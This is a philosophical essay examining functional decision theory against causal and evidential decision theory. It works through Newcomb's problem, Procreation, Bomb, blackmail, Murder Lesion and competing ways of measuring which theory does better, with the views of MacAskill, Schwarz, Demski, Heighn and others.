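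The critics are right about this, but their own side has the same difficulty. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. Supporters of CDT can use this distinction to answer the argument that one-boxers are richer. Most one-boxers found a full box and most two-boxers found an empty one, so they had different opportunities. Among people whose boxes had the same contents, those who took both are $1,000 richer. But someone who thinks that an agent's choice settles the forecast will say that the two-boxers also had the opportunity to win a million.

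Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents this dispute as a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Chloe complains that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities. When Erica presses her to say which comparison would be fair, Chloe ends up repeating familiar formulations of CDT. Schwarz argues that supporters of EDT have the same problem, because their appeal to the wealth of one-boxers, once spelled out, has EDT as a premise.

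The next table compares FDT and CDT agents using only problems that a defender of FDT should accept as fair. It first compares agents who are in the same situation when they choose, and then compares the agents' prospects before anyone has made a forecast or a related choice. In the second comparison, the predictor and Alice are perfectly reliable, and the fathers are 99% reliable.

| Problem | Same situation when they choose | Prospects beforehand |
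|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | CDT ahead by $1,000 | FDT ahead by $999,000 |
| Procreation* | CDT ahead by $900,000 | FDT ahead by $89,000 |
| Alice works out each dog-walker's own choice | CDT ahead by $9 | FDT ahead by $1 |

CDT wins every row by one comparison, and FDT by the other. So the charge that each side's standard favours its own theory is correct, at least for these cases.

A defender could accept the neutral test, admit that FDT loses in Procreation and the dog-walking case, and argue that such cases are rare. One reader made a similar argument about the Revenge in a 2023 comment on Schwarz's post. The reader argued that people often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while vengeful demons are uncommon. Schwarz answered that Newcomb-like problems may be less common than this suggests, because real people care about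 more than money. Procreation and the dog-walking case still seem rare. Alice's trick, for example, works only if somebody calculates what FDT recommends and sets everyone's wages by the answer.

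## Which other agents share one's decision procedure

Alice's trick works only because Fred's pay depends on the output of the theory he follows. The other counterexamples need a similar link. FDT gives the same advice as CDT unless the father's choice, the blackmailer's letter or the bomb depends on what the agent's procedure outputs. Critics doubt there is any fact about where such links exist, and if they are right, FDT gives no definite advice in these cases.

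Defenders of functional decision theory could reply that very few people share one's decision procedure. If so, perhaps the father in Procreation doesn't share his child's, and the theory would no longer give the bad advice.

### Predictors who copy nobody

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running the agent's procedure. The predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. He might know how the agent has chosen before, or have painted the transparent box her favourite colour so that she is likely to take it. With the usual sums of money, EDT recommends taking one box as long as his accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

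If none of these predictors runs the agent's procedure, FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its motivation, because the intuition in favour of taking only one box does not seem to depend on how the predictor works.

Defenders of FDT mostly accept the advice and deny that it counts against the theory. Soares and Levinstein give a similar example, in which 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both. This seems right, but EDT also recommends it, because an agent who knows her own eye colour or nationality, and knows that the predictor looks at nothing else, learns nothing about the box from her choice. So these cases don't show that FDT fails to capture the reasoning of ordinary one-boxers.

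MacAskill needs a trait that the agent can't observe in herself. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a gene that makes people likelier to take two boxes. If the predictor checks for the gene, taking one box is good evidence that the box is full, so EDT recommends it. FDT recommends two boxes, because the agent either had the gene or lacked it before she decided. Demski is content with this result. He distinguishes "evidential" Newcomb problems from "functional" ones and doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares would want to take one box in both, since they already endorse smoking in the smoking lesion problem, which has the same structure as the gene case.

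Demski also thinks nationality might provide a weak link. Suppose 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that is connected with why they take two boxes. If one of them supposes that her procedure outputs "one box", perhaps she should suppose that the others who grew up with the tale take one box too. But a change in a tenth of the population might not alter a prediction about Scots in general.

The creators of FDT have loosened their account of what a predictor must do. In the 2017 version of their paper, Soares and Levinstein inferred from the predictor's accuracy that he must run an algorithm very highly correlated with the agent's. The journal version assumes only that the prediction depends on her algorithm "in some way". In one of its examples, Death consults an appointment book to find out which city you will be in. Although nothing in the book runs your procedure, they argue that if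 you consider the book reliable, its entry depends on your output, and you should choose accordingly.

This covers many more predictors, but it makes eye colour harder to exclude. A book that lists every blue-eyed person as a two-boxer is also right about them 99% of the time. The difference must be that a good appointment book would have had a different entry if your procedure had a different output, while your eyes would have been blue either way. That is surely the distinction they want, but it relies on the relation that needs explaining.

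### From a mere cause to a predictor

MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line between predictors and other physical processes, when no such line exists in the world. In his first case, a physical process S, like the lesion, inclines people to take one box and also causes money to be in box B. FDT recommends taking both boxes. In the second case, S works through another person, who checks whether S will make the agent take one box and fills box B if so. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends taking one box, because someone is making a prediction, although the money still depends on S. He then imagines a series of cases in which S itself becomes more complicated until it resembles a predictor. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's recommendation.

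In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn answers that FDT's recommendation depends on whether something computes the same function as the agent, not on whether another agent is involved. A person who merely checks for S doesn't compute that function, so FDT recommends taking both boxes in both of the original cases. This answers the objection about the added person but not the one about the series, because a process that starts as a lesion and ends as a full simulation has to start computing the agent's function at some point.

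Several commenters replied that every decision theory has sharp switches. If the price of one hotel slowly rises, at some point a traveller will switch to another. But when she switches, the two hotels are almost equally good for her. With FDT, if dependence is all or nothing and the predictor is perfect, taking one box is worth $1,000 less than taking both just before the switch, and $999,000 more just after it.

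The jump disappears if the agent is unsure whether the prediction depends on her output. Let *c* be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise the contents of the box have nothing to do with her. Then:

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = c × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This rises smoothly with *c* and is zero when *c* is 0.001, so the advice changes at the point where the options are equally good, as with the hotels. Demski makes the same comparison with CDT, whose advice can also change when an agent becomes slightly more confident in one causal story than another.

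This reply is good only if there is a fact about whether S computes the agent's procedure. Otherwise, *c* is not the probability of anything. A defender could use a degree of similarity instead, but Soares and Levinstein admit that there is no full theory of similarity between algorithms either.

### Whether two systems compute the same function

MacAskill argues that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. In his example, a foreign calculator prints a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each result. If it means the opposite abroad, both calculators compute the same thing in different notation. MacAskill thinks that physically there are just two devices, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how people choose to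 interpret the displays. If so, whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm also depends on an arbitrary choice.

Heighn replies that FDT concerns functions, not algorithms. Counting sort and Quicksort are different algorithms, but both put a list in order, so they compute the same function. A predictor may therefore reach the agent's answer using a different algorithm. This distinction doesn't solve the problem of the minus sign, and Heighn grants that MacAskill could make the same argument about functions. Heighn answers that the foreign calculator computes a different function but has to work out the ordinary sum first, so both calculators depend on that sum.

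One reader asked why we couldn't equally say that the ordinary calculator works out −4 and then drops the sign. Nothing in the example favours either description. But another reader noted that FDT doesn't have to choose between them, because it only needs the two displays to vary together.

A simpler reply uses an example from one of MacAskill's commenters, in which a simulation outputs "deux boîtes" when the agent outputs "two boxes". The predictor leaves the box empty in response to either output. The agent needs to know how the contents of the box vary with her procedure, and this doesn't depend on what the outputs are called.

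This resolves the calculator case, but not MacAskill's further worry that too many things will count as copies. If one can relabel freely, some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's procedure. When she supposes that her procedure has a different output, she would then have to suppose that the economy is different too, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to her choice of boxes. Heighn's move from algorithms to functions makes the problem worse, because functions are easier to match. If one considers only a single input with two possible outputs, a light switch computes the same function as the agent half the time.

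In *On implementing a computation*, Chalmers (1994) offers a stricter standard, on which a physical system implements a computation only if the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Roughly, the system's parts must affect one another as the steps of the computation require, including in circumstances that never arise. Chalmers designed the account partly to answer John Searle, who had argued that on a loose enough standard almost any complicated object, even a wall, runs almost any program. The light switch fails Chalmers's test, and the economy almost certainly does too.

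Philosophers still disagree about what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, defends the looser standard, on which a mapping from physical states to computational ones is enough. He accepts that a computation is then something an observer ascribes to the system rather than an intrinsic property of it. This view is close to MacAskill's.

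Even if Chalmers is right, his account doesn't fit FDT well. It would count a duplicate or a faithful simulation as a copy, as FDT requires. But his criterion is a system's internal workings, and a predictor can compute the agent's function without resembling her internally. Death's appointment book computes nothing. So a standard strict enough to exclude the economy would also exclude many of the predictors FDT was meant to handle.

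Demski thinks that, even apart from FDT, he needs there to be a fact about which computations are running. For example, someone who believes that minds are computations needs such a fact to say which organisms are suffering. So followers of FDT aren't the only people who need one, but the need extends only to people who hold that view of the mind. A follower of CDT can decide how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem without such a fact.

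### Supposing that a function has another output

None of these difficulties arise with an exact duplicate, but the agent must still suppose that her function has an output it does not have. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* is devoted to this problem, which it separates from the complaint about counterintuitive advice. Schwarz explains in his referee report why he finds the supposition so troubling.

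Mathematicians seem to suppose impossible things when they argue by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive an absurdity. In such arguments they accept that whatever follows from the supposition would be the case. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so an FDT agent can't work out expected utilities this way. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then on the supposition that it recommends two, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

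MacAskill argues that looking for the nearest world in which the falsehood holds doesn't help either. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 might contain no atoms and nothing of value.

The essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists five ways to understand that false sum, each of which yields a different world. For example, addition might be normal except for this one pair of numbers, the plus sign might stand for some other operation, or "1048" might name a different number. Similarly, a decision procedure might differ only for the present input or might work differently throughout. If the son in Procreation supposes that only the procedure's output for his exact circumstances is different, a father in slightly different circumstances is unaffected. If the son instead supposes that the procedure is generally less willing to accept misery, many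 of his ancestors might have chosen differently.

Schwarz argues more generally that philosophers understand fairly well what it is to suppose that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time. But they have no good models for supposing that a general proposition is different, even when it could have been. FDT needs this general kind of supposition, because its supposition isn't limited to any time or place. It is therefore unclear which of the procedure's other outputs stay fixed, and in the procreation problem, whether the line of fathers and sons continues depends on which ones do.

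The essay also suggests a way to turn the problem into a method, though it says this probably won't work. If supposing the wrong output lets one prove anything, then one could rule out every output that leads to a contradiction, and whatever remains is what FDT recommends. But this presupposes an answer, because FDT is supposed to choose an output by comparing how well each would turn out, which one can't do by discarding all the outputs but one.

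Schwarz's remaining worry is about probability. Suppose the agent is certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, and these axioms entail that her procedure does not output A. By the rules of probability, she must also be certain of anything that follows from those axioms, so she must give probability 1 to the procedure's not outputting A even while supposing that it does. Schwarz notes that this matters for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, in the FDT paper, that they can adapt a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. The theorem derives the rule of maximising expected utility from more basic constraints on preference, but it assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something.

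Demski's partial answer appeals to logical induction, a generalisation of probability theory that doesn't require an agent to be certain of everything her beliefs entail. It shows that one can reason sensibly while unsure about mathematics. But he concedes that so far it has yielded only a conditional closer in spirit to EDT than to FDT. He thinks these suppositions are so hard to define that the difficulty would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it.

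In practice, people who calculate what FDT recommends avoid the contradictions by changing the output in a diagram whose arrows show what depends on what. The diagram contains no arithmetic that could conflict with the change. The calculations for Procreation and Bomb work this way and are coherent, but they require someone to decide where the arrows go.

Demski is willing to treat examples of bad advice as extra requirements on how these suppositions should behave, rather than as objections to the whole project. That is a sensible way to develop a theory, but if defenders draw the arrows so that FDT gives good advice, they can't also cite that advice as evidence for FDT.

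### Whether ordinary probabilities could do the work

An obvious way to avoid impossible suppositions is to use conditional probabilities. The agent doesn't yet know what her procedure will output, so she can ask what she would expect if she learned that it outputs "one box". Bentham's Bulldog argues that this repair turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT. If she learned that her procedure outputs "one box", she would think it less likely that she has the gene for taking two, so she would take one box even from the predictor who checks for the gene. By the same reasoning, she would give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem, which FDT was supposed to get right.

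One could restrict the repair to what the agent would learn about other algorithms. Bentham's Bulldog answers with a case in which the lesion harms nobody directly. Instead, an algorithm checks whether a person has the lesion and, if so, worsens her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Not smoking is then evidence that the algorithm did not worsen her health, so she still refrains under the restricted repair. He concludes that defenders need a measure of similarity between algorithms that is neither statistical nor based on irrelevant resemblances, such as whether two people make the same jokes, and he doubts that there is one.

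This seems too pessimistic about exact copies. We don't need a general measure of similarity to see that two working calculators of the same model will agree. But the lack of one is a serious problem for anyone who wants FDT to cover brothers, good judges of character, or fathers.

### Whether CDT has the same problem

Demski's broadest reply is that CDT also takes a structure as given. A CDT agent needs to know what causes what, and the theory doesn't explain how she finds out. He credits this point to Yudkowsky's earlier work. He also doubts that causes are easier to identify than shared decision procedures. Suppose a robot repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. Since both players always make the same move, the robot might more easily conclude that it controls both than work out that they run on separate computers.

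The robot might reach that conclusion, but one could learn to "control" a gene in the same way, by noticing that the gene always matches one's choices. Demski grants that a structure learned this way would be somewhat accidental and might not suit FDT.

Demski also argued that physics is itself mathematics, so supposing a different physical event already means supposing a different mathematical fact. A commenter objected that one can describe a physical system with equations and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument in that form.

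Yudkowsky and Soares also object that CDT requires the agent to imagine her act changing while the output of her decision function stays the same. Schwarz, in a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes, replies that when a CDT agent considers taking one box, she considers a situation in which her decision function outputs "one box". He says this situation is possible because she could have been someone who runs a different function.

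Functional decision theory therefore faces a harder problem here than causal decision theory. Causal claims raise hard philosophical problems, but an experimenter can often change one thing and see what else changes. Nobody can change what a function outputs for a given input. At most, an experimenter can change which function a person or a machine runs and see whether the predictor's forecasts change too. That would be good evidence of a link, but it would only show what follows from a possible change, not what would follow if the same function gave a different output for the same input.

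### Murder Lesion

Soares and Levinstein have trouble with the arrows in FDT's graph when they discuss Murder Lesion, an alleged counterexample to FDT based on a case that Joyce had examined at length. An agent is pointing a gun at a despot and cares only about what is best for her country. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. The agent doesn't know whether she has the lesion.

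Given that 20% of people have the lesion, shooting has an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so those who shoot get −16.7 on average. EDT therefore recommends not shooting. A CDT agent wavers, because the more she expects to shoot, the more likely she thinks she is to have the lesion. The fear is that an FDT agent will either waver in the same way or shoot even though people who shoot do badly on average.

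Soares and Levinstein reply that the case is underspecified. FDT is a fixed function, so a lesion can't alter what it recommends, only whether the agent follows the recommendation. In their model, everyone has a built-in bias towards shooting or abstaining. The bias is towards shooting with probability *x* in people with the lesion and 1 − *x* in people without it. Everyone acts on their bias automatically with probability *y* and otherwise does what FDT recommends. FDT's recommendation matters only in the remaining 1 − *y* of cases, which are no more likely than others to involve the lesion. Recommending "shoot" therefore adds 2 − 2*y* to expected utility, so FDT recommends shooting.

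But the model doesn't fit the case. If FDT recommends shooting, the only people who don't shoot are those who abstain automatically. Their share must be 0.2 among people with the lesion, so (1 − *x*)*y* = 0.2, and 0.9 among people without it, so *xy* = 0.9. Adding the two equations gives *y* = 1.1, which is impossible because *y* is a probability.

One can repair the model by supposing that 10% of each group follow FDT. Of the people with the lesion, another 70% shoot automatically and 20% abstain automatically, and everyone else without the lesion abstains. If FDT recommends shooting, then 80% of people with the lesion shoot and 10% of people without it do, as the case requires. Followers of FDT are no more likely than anyone else to have the lesion, so shooting is worth 2 on average to each of them. People who shoot have a bad record because of those who shoot without deliberating, and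 FDT's advice to shoot seems right.

The description of the case suggests something else, however. Perhaps the lesion matters after the agent has decided, because it gives her the nerve to carry out her decision. Suppose that everyone follows FDT, but only 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of the others can go through with shooting. The output "shoot" is then worth:

0.2 × 0.8 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = −4

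FDT now recommends not shooting, because the agent sets the output of her procedure and not the act. She therefore has to allow for the chance that she will lose her nerve, which is much greater if her hands are steady. Soares and Levinstein could have used this version to show an advantage of FDT.

Murder Lesion is therefore not a good counterexample. But FDT gives opposite advice in the two versions only because they differ in which part of the agent's mind counts as her procedure. Soares and Levinstein have to make the same choice in a case where an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but suspects that only a psychopath would press it. They treat psychopathy as a matter of what the agent's procedure would output, so she doesn't press the button. They acknowledge in a note that psychopathy could instead be treated like the lesion, as something that bypasses the agent's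 reasoning.

### A pragmatic version

In July 2026, the defender who compared Bomb to ransomware proposed a "pragmatic FDT" that does without a general theory of sameness or of impossible suppositions. An agent who follows it decides in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and its expected utility. This is her baseline.
2. She searches for parts of the world whose behaviour probably corresponds to her own decision process.
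3. For each correspondence, she finds the choice that would be best if the matching part of the world followed suit. She weights this by the probability that the correspondence is real, and assumes that otherwise the world stays as it is in the baseline.
4. If the best of these results beats the baseline, she adopts that choice. If none does, she does what CDT recommends.

Two processes correspond if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one turns them into those of the other. So the foreign calculator corresponds to the ordinary one, whatever its minus sign means. The match may be partial. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, for example, the agent only needs to know that both players will cooperate or both will defect.

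An agent uses ordinary methods to find correspondences between decision procedures. An exact copy or a faithful simulation hardly needs checking. Two chess programs may work differently but always pick the same move. Two negotiators from the same culture may respond alike to a low offer but differ in every other respect. If the agent can't look inside a system, she can test it on many inputs, looking for one where its output differs from that of the process she is comparing it with. If someone claims to be a predictor, she can run randomised trials to find out whether he is tracking people's decisions or relying on something like a gene.

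The agent's search also has to find a correspondence she can use. The defender notes that nobody has proposed a plausible correspondence between a brain and the US economy that a person could benefit from, so the agent can ignore MacAskill's worry. She takes one box if the predictor simulates her, and both if the predictor relies on her nationality or genes. If the predictor is a human who is a good judge of people, she usually takes both, and he usually predicts that she will. If she is clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box there and two in reality. The advice changes more than once along MacAskill's series, and the defender sees nothing wrong with that, because the advice depends on what the agent can exploit.

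This is an improvement because a person could carry out these checks, but they still require a counterfactual judgment. To know that a gene isn't a usable correspondence, she has to judge that the gene would have been the same if she had decided differently. The defender settles this by asking whether anyone could ever observe the gene changing with the decision. That test is reasonable, though it relies on the agent's ability to imagine the right experiments.

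The baseline causes a bigger problem if it takes the agent's observations as given, as CDT does. An agent who can see that both boxes are full then starts from $1,001,000. Taking one box yields at most $1,000,000, so she never adopts it. For the same reason, the hitchhiker who has reached the city keeps his $1,000.

In Bomb, however, the baseline is a loss of $100. If the predictor's simulation also saw a bomb, taking Left should cost almost nothing. If her life is worth $1,000,000 to her, as before, Left beats the baseline as long as the probability that the correspondence is real is above 99.99%. On this reading, pragmatic FDT still recommends taking Left, which people find its most absurd advice, even though it gives up the advice they find most attractive.

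The alternative is to evaluate the baseline from before she observed anything. This brings back the advice about transparent boxes and the other counterexamples in their original form.

Blackmail raises a similar doubt. If a blackmailer demands $10,000 and threatens $100,000 of harm, refusing beats the baseline whenever the correspondence is more than 90% likely, so under the four steps the agent should refuse. The defender also recommends refusal to the company facing ransomware. Yet he says that the agent falls back on CDT when others try to extort money from her by predicting what she will do.

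### Whether an ordinary father qualifies

If the baseline takes the son's existence as given, pragmatic FDT recommends staying childless in Procreation, because that is worth $1,000,000 and no output can beat it, whatever his father was like. If the baseline doesn't take his existence as given, the recommendation depends on whether the father's decision corresponds to the son's.

An ordinary father would almost certainly fail the test. He is not a copy or simulation of his son, and he probably never compared expected utilities. MacAskill says he runs none of the three theories himself and nearly always relies on rough rules of thumb, and most fathers presumably do the same. Shared genes and upbringing may well make a father and son alike, but the father is then like the predictor who checks for a gene, because the son's decision doesn't affect what the son inherited.

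The son couldn't learn whether his decision corresponds to his father's by surveying other families, because every father in the survey would have chosen to have a child, whatever the sons decided. He could ask his father about other decisions, but even frequent agreement about careers or money would be weak evidence about a choice in which one of them would have to accept a miserable life.

Ordinary fathers usually have children for reasons of their own, so the son's credence that his father used the same decision procedure should be low. FDT would recommend having a child only if that credence were quite high, so it doesn't recommend that ordinary people have children who will make them miserable.

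Schwarz's son, though, has reason to believe that his father, unlike an ordinary father, faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If both men carefully apply that theory to the same figures, they are like two calculators working out the same sum. They may use different methods, but the defender's own list includes different programs that perform the same task. Excluding this father would also mean excluding a predictor who works out what an agent will do by applying the agent's theory to the agent's situation.

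### What a narrower class of copies would change

The following table shows what FDT recommends under three standards for what depends on the agent's output. Under the narrowest, something depends on her output only if it computes the same function or responds to a computation of that function. Under the middle one, something depends on her output if it would have been different had her output been different, by whatever means. Under the widest, any correlation with her output is enough. The table assumes that the links are strong enough to matter and that the agent doesn't hold her observations fixed.

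| Problem | Same function only | Anything that tracks the output | Any correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, predictor simulates the agent | one box | one box | one box |
| Bomb, simulated agent also sees a bomb | Left | Left | Left |
| Procreation, father followed FDT | child | child | child |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, driver reads faces | keep the $1,000 | pay | pay |
| Blackmail for $10,000, blackmailer judges character | pay | refuse | refuse |
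| Newcomb's problem, predictor checks for a gene | two boxes | two boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | smoke | refrain |
| Procreation, father merely resembles his son | no child | no child | child |

Defenders give up nothing by moving from the widest standard to the middle one. They never wanted to take one box because of a gene, and the middle standard avoids the bad advice about ordinary fathers. But it is also the standard that nobody has managed to define.

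The narrowest standard is clearer and leads to better advice about the blackmailer. But the reasoning that lets the victim pay him also lets the hitchhiker cheat a driver who reads faces. The driver and the blackmailer both predict what someone will do from what he is like, so it is hard to see how a defender could count one as sharing that person's decision procedure but not the other.

No standard for what counts as a copy helps FDT with Bomb or with the version of the procreation problem in which the father followed FDT. The predictor in Bomb does the same thing as the simulating predictor in Newcomb's problem, so any definition of a copy that includes one will include the other. To take one box in Newcomb's problem and still avoid the bomb, an agent would have to treat what she can see as fixed when she compares her options. But she would then also take both boxes when they are transparent,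 and in Parfit's hitchhiker she would refuse to pay the driver once she was safely in the city.

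## Rational acts and advantageous dispositions

A critic can explain why the hitchhiker who pays does well without agreeing that she should pay. Being the kind of person who pays gets her out of the desert, but once she is in the city, paying only costs her $1,000. On this view, the cases in favour of functional decision theory show only that it can be good to have a disposition to act irrationally. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid writes, "Sometimes, it pays to be irrational." He thinks a decision theory should specify what it is rational to do, not what kind of agent to be.

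A reader of Schwarz's post suggested that it only helps to have others *believe* one is irrational, and that a clever person could fake irrationality. Schwarz agreed that such a reputation is valuable but thought that really being irrational would help too, since a reliable predictor would then very probably have put the million in the box.

Another reader told omnizoid to stop using the word "rational" and ask what people are trying to achieve. The reader thought FDT was the clear winner if it makes people better off on average and CDT only lets them congratulate themselves. The reader is right that the dispute shouldn't be about who gets to use a flattering word. But a woman looking at a bomb can ask which box to take without using that word, and she still needs to know why how well FDT agents do on average should matter to her choice.

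### Judging acts and judging ways of deciding

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill borrows a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. In chess, the criterion of success is checkmate. A player who thought only about checkmate would play badly, so good players follow rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and also that people produce more wellbeing if they keep promises without calculating the consequences.

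MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which theory would give an agent the most lifetime utility if she used it to make decisions. That question is about decision procedures, whereas CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts. He therefore finds it odd that their paper compares FDT with CDT and EDT as rivals.

A defender of FDT suggests that someone who does not feel like exercising today should ask whether she wants to be a person who skips exercise, because if she skips today she will probably skip tomorrow. This is good advice, but CDT supports it too, since skipping today helps cause the habit. The example fits the distinction between acts and dispositions, because thinking about what kind of person to be can be an efficient way to choose acts with good effects.

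FDT could instead be an indirect criterion for acts. MacAskill's example of an indirect theory is Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, which judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best rules. If FDT works this way, taking Left in Bomb is right because it follows the best rule, even though breaking the rule would save the agent's life. Rule-consequentialists are often asked why, in such cases, someone who values a rule for its results should follow it when she knows the results will be terrible.

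MacAskill prefers to judge acts and dispositions separately. Under what he calls global CDT, the right act is the one with the best expected effects, and the right disposition is the one whose possession would have the best expected effects. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is a cooperator, for example because other people can recognise cooperators and prefer to deal with them. MacAskill doesn't call this "rational irrationality", because it is the act of cooperating that is irrational and the disposition leading to it that is rational.

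This describes blackmail and Bomb well if one judges the disposition at the right time. A disposition to refuse the blackmailer or to take Left is useful until someone makes the forecast, and after that it can only do harm.

Omnizoid applies the same diagnosis to Procreation, but there the man benefited from his father's disposition, not his own. Under global CDT, the man should stay childless and also be the sort of person who stays childless. Someone who defends FDT only as an account of useful dispositions can therefore keep its advice about blackmail and perhaps Bomb, but not about Procreation.

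Global CDT has its own difficulty, since it recommends that the victim be firmly disposed to refuse and also that she pay when the letter comes, and nobody can do both. MacAskill can answer that these are two separate evaluations and that nothing guarantees one person can satisfy both. That seems right, but a person who wants advice has to know whether she can still choose, which depends on how firmly her disposition fixes what she does.

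### What it means to get more utility

Yudkowsky and Soares do not accept that the advantageous disposition can so easily differ from the disposition to act rationally. They argue that everyone, including followers of CDT and EDT, would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They say it would be strange if parents had to hide decision theory textbooks from their children to keep them from adopting the correct theory and doing worse.

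MacAskill replies that the theory he would hope his daughter followed depends on what the world is like. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she followed anything else. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she followed EDT. The argument is also odd because it depends on what would be good news about a daughter, which is the kind of question that EDT tells people to ask about their own acts. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that question as a guide to action, since FDT agents smoke in the smoking lesion problem even though smoking is bad news.

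MacAskill also complains that they use "more utility" in several senses. At least four are worth separating, because they give different results:

- how well an agent does in the situation she actually faces
- how well she can expect to do over her lifetime, given that her disposition affects which situations she faces
- how well followers of a theory do on average across a population
- how well a policy does under the prior, if everything that FDT treats as depending on the agent's output varies with it

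The table applies these measures to the three main counterexamples, with the same figures as before. The blackmailer demands $10,000, exposure costs $100,000, and she threatens 99% of those who would pay and 1% of those who would refuse. In Bomb, the agent values her life at $1,000,000 and the simulated agent also saw a bomb. In Procreation, the father followed FDT and was 99% likely to have a child. The lifetime figures are for an agent who meets only the one problem and whose disposition was in place before anyone made a forecast. EDT and CDT agents make the same choices in all three cases.

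| Measure | Blackmail | Bomb | Procreation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation faced | CDT ahead by $90,000 | CDT ahead by $999,900 | CDT ahead by $900,000 |
| Lifetime | FDT ahead by $8,900 | FDT ahead by about $100 | CDT ahead by $900,000 |
| Population average | FDT ahead by $8,900 | FDT ahead by about $100 | CDT ahead by $891,000 |
| Prior, with FDT's dependences | FDT ahead by $8,900 | FDT ahead by about $100 | FDT ahead by $89,000 |

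The population figure for Procreation counts sons who never exist as receiving nothing. Even so, FDT loses by every measure except the one in which the father's choice can vary with the son's output.

In Bomb, by contrast, FDT's advantage is as reliable as its defenders say, though it doesn't help the woman who finds a bomb. If eight billion people faced the case and all followed FDT, they would save about $800 billion in total, and the chance that any of them burned would be less than one in a hundred trillion.

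Schwarz prefers a test that ignores how a decision problem came about. This test favours CDT, as in the top row of the table, though he admits he cannot prove that it is the better test. He also sees no guarantee that FDT agents do better over a lifetime, because someone might give them worse options. In *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1*, Heighn uses a lifetime measure when he asks which theory people would want to run, knowing that they might meet a blackmailer.

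Bentham's Bulldog argues that EDT agents do better on average in the smoking lesion problem, because they smoke less and smokers have worse health. This follows only if people with the lesion are less likely to adopt EDT. If the lesion is equally common among followers of every theory, EDT agents get cancer as often as everyone else and also miss the pleasure of smoking.

### Why no measure is neutral

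In *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, Caspar Oesterheld doubts that any measure could settle such disputes. There is no agreed way to tell which theory does better even in a single problem, and he thinks choosing a measure is probably as hard as choosing a theory. Given a plausible measure, it is fairly easy to work out which theory goes with it, and vice versa.

Heighn disagreed, pointing out that decision problems come with utilities, which one can add up. To show that EDT is wrong, he proposed an experiment with 1,000 people, based on the XOR Blackmail problem. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfectly reliable and honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either she has no termites and would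 pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and would not pay.

An EDT agent pays because, given that she has the letter, paying means she has no termites and refusing means she does. CDT and FDT agents refuse because paying does not affect whether they have termites.

Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 houses have termites, which costs the group $500 million. If everyone would pay, the letters go to the 500 people without termites, who pay the predictor a total of $500,000. If everyone would refuse, the letters go to the 500 people with termites, and nobody pays the predictor. Refusers therefore lose $500 less per person on average, as Heighn expected.

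But a supporter of EDT can restrict the comparison to people who received letters, since only they have a decision to make. Those who pay lose $1,000 each, and those who refuse lose $1,000,000 each. A supporter of CDT will answer that this compares people without termites to people with them, and that among people whose houses are in the same condition, those who pay always lose $1,000 more. All three comparisons use the same utilities. To choose between them, one must decide which facts to hold fixed when the agent's choice changes, and CDT, EDT and FDT disagree about this.

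Procreation also illustrates Oesterheld's point. The last two rows of the table favour different theories in this problem, and choosing between them requires first deciding whether the son should treat his father's choice as depending on his own.

To measure success in the situation an agent faces, we must also decide what belongs to that situation, as the termites show. In Bomb, though, nothing relevant is hidden, so anyone who uses this measure will get the same answer. Critics have good reason to prefer such cases, because a defender of FDT has to reject the measure itself and cannot just say that the critics misapplied it.

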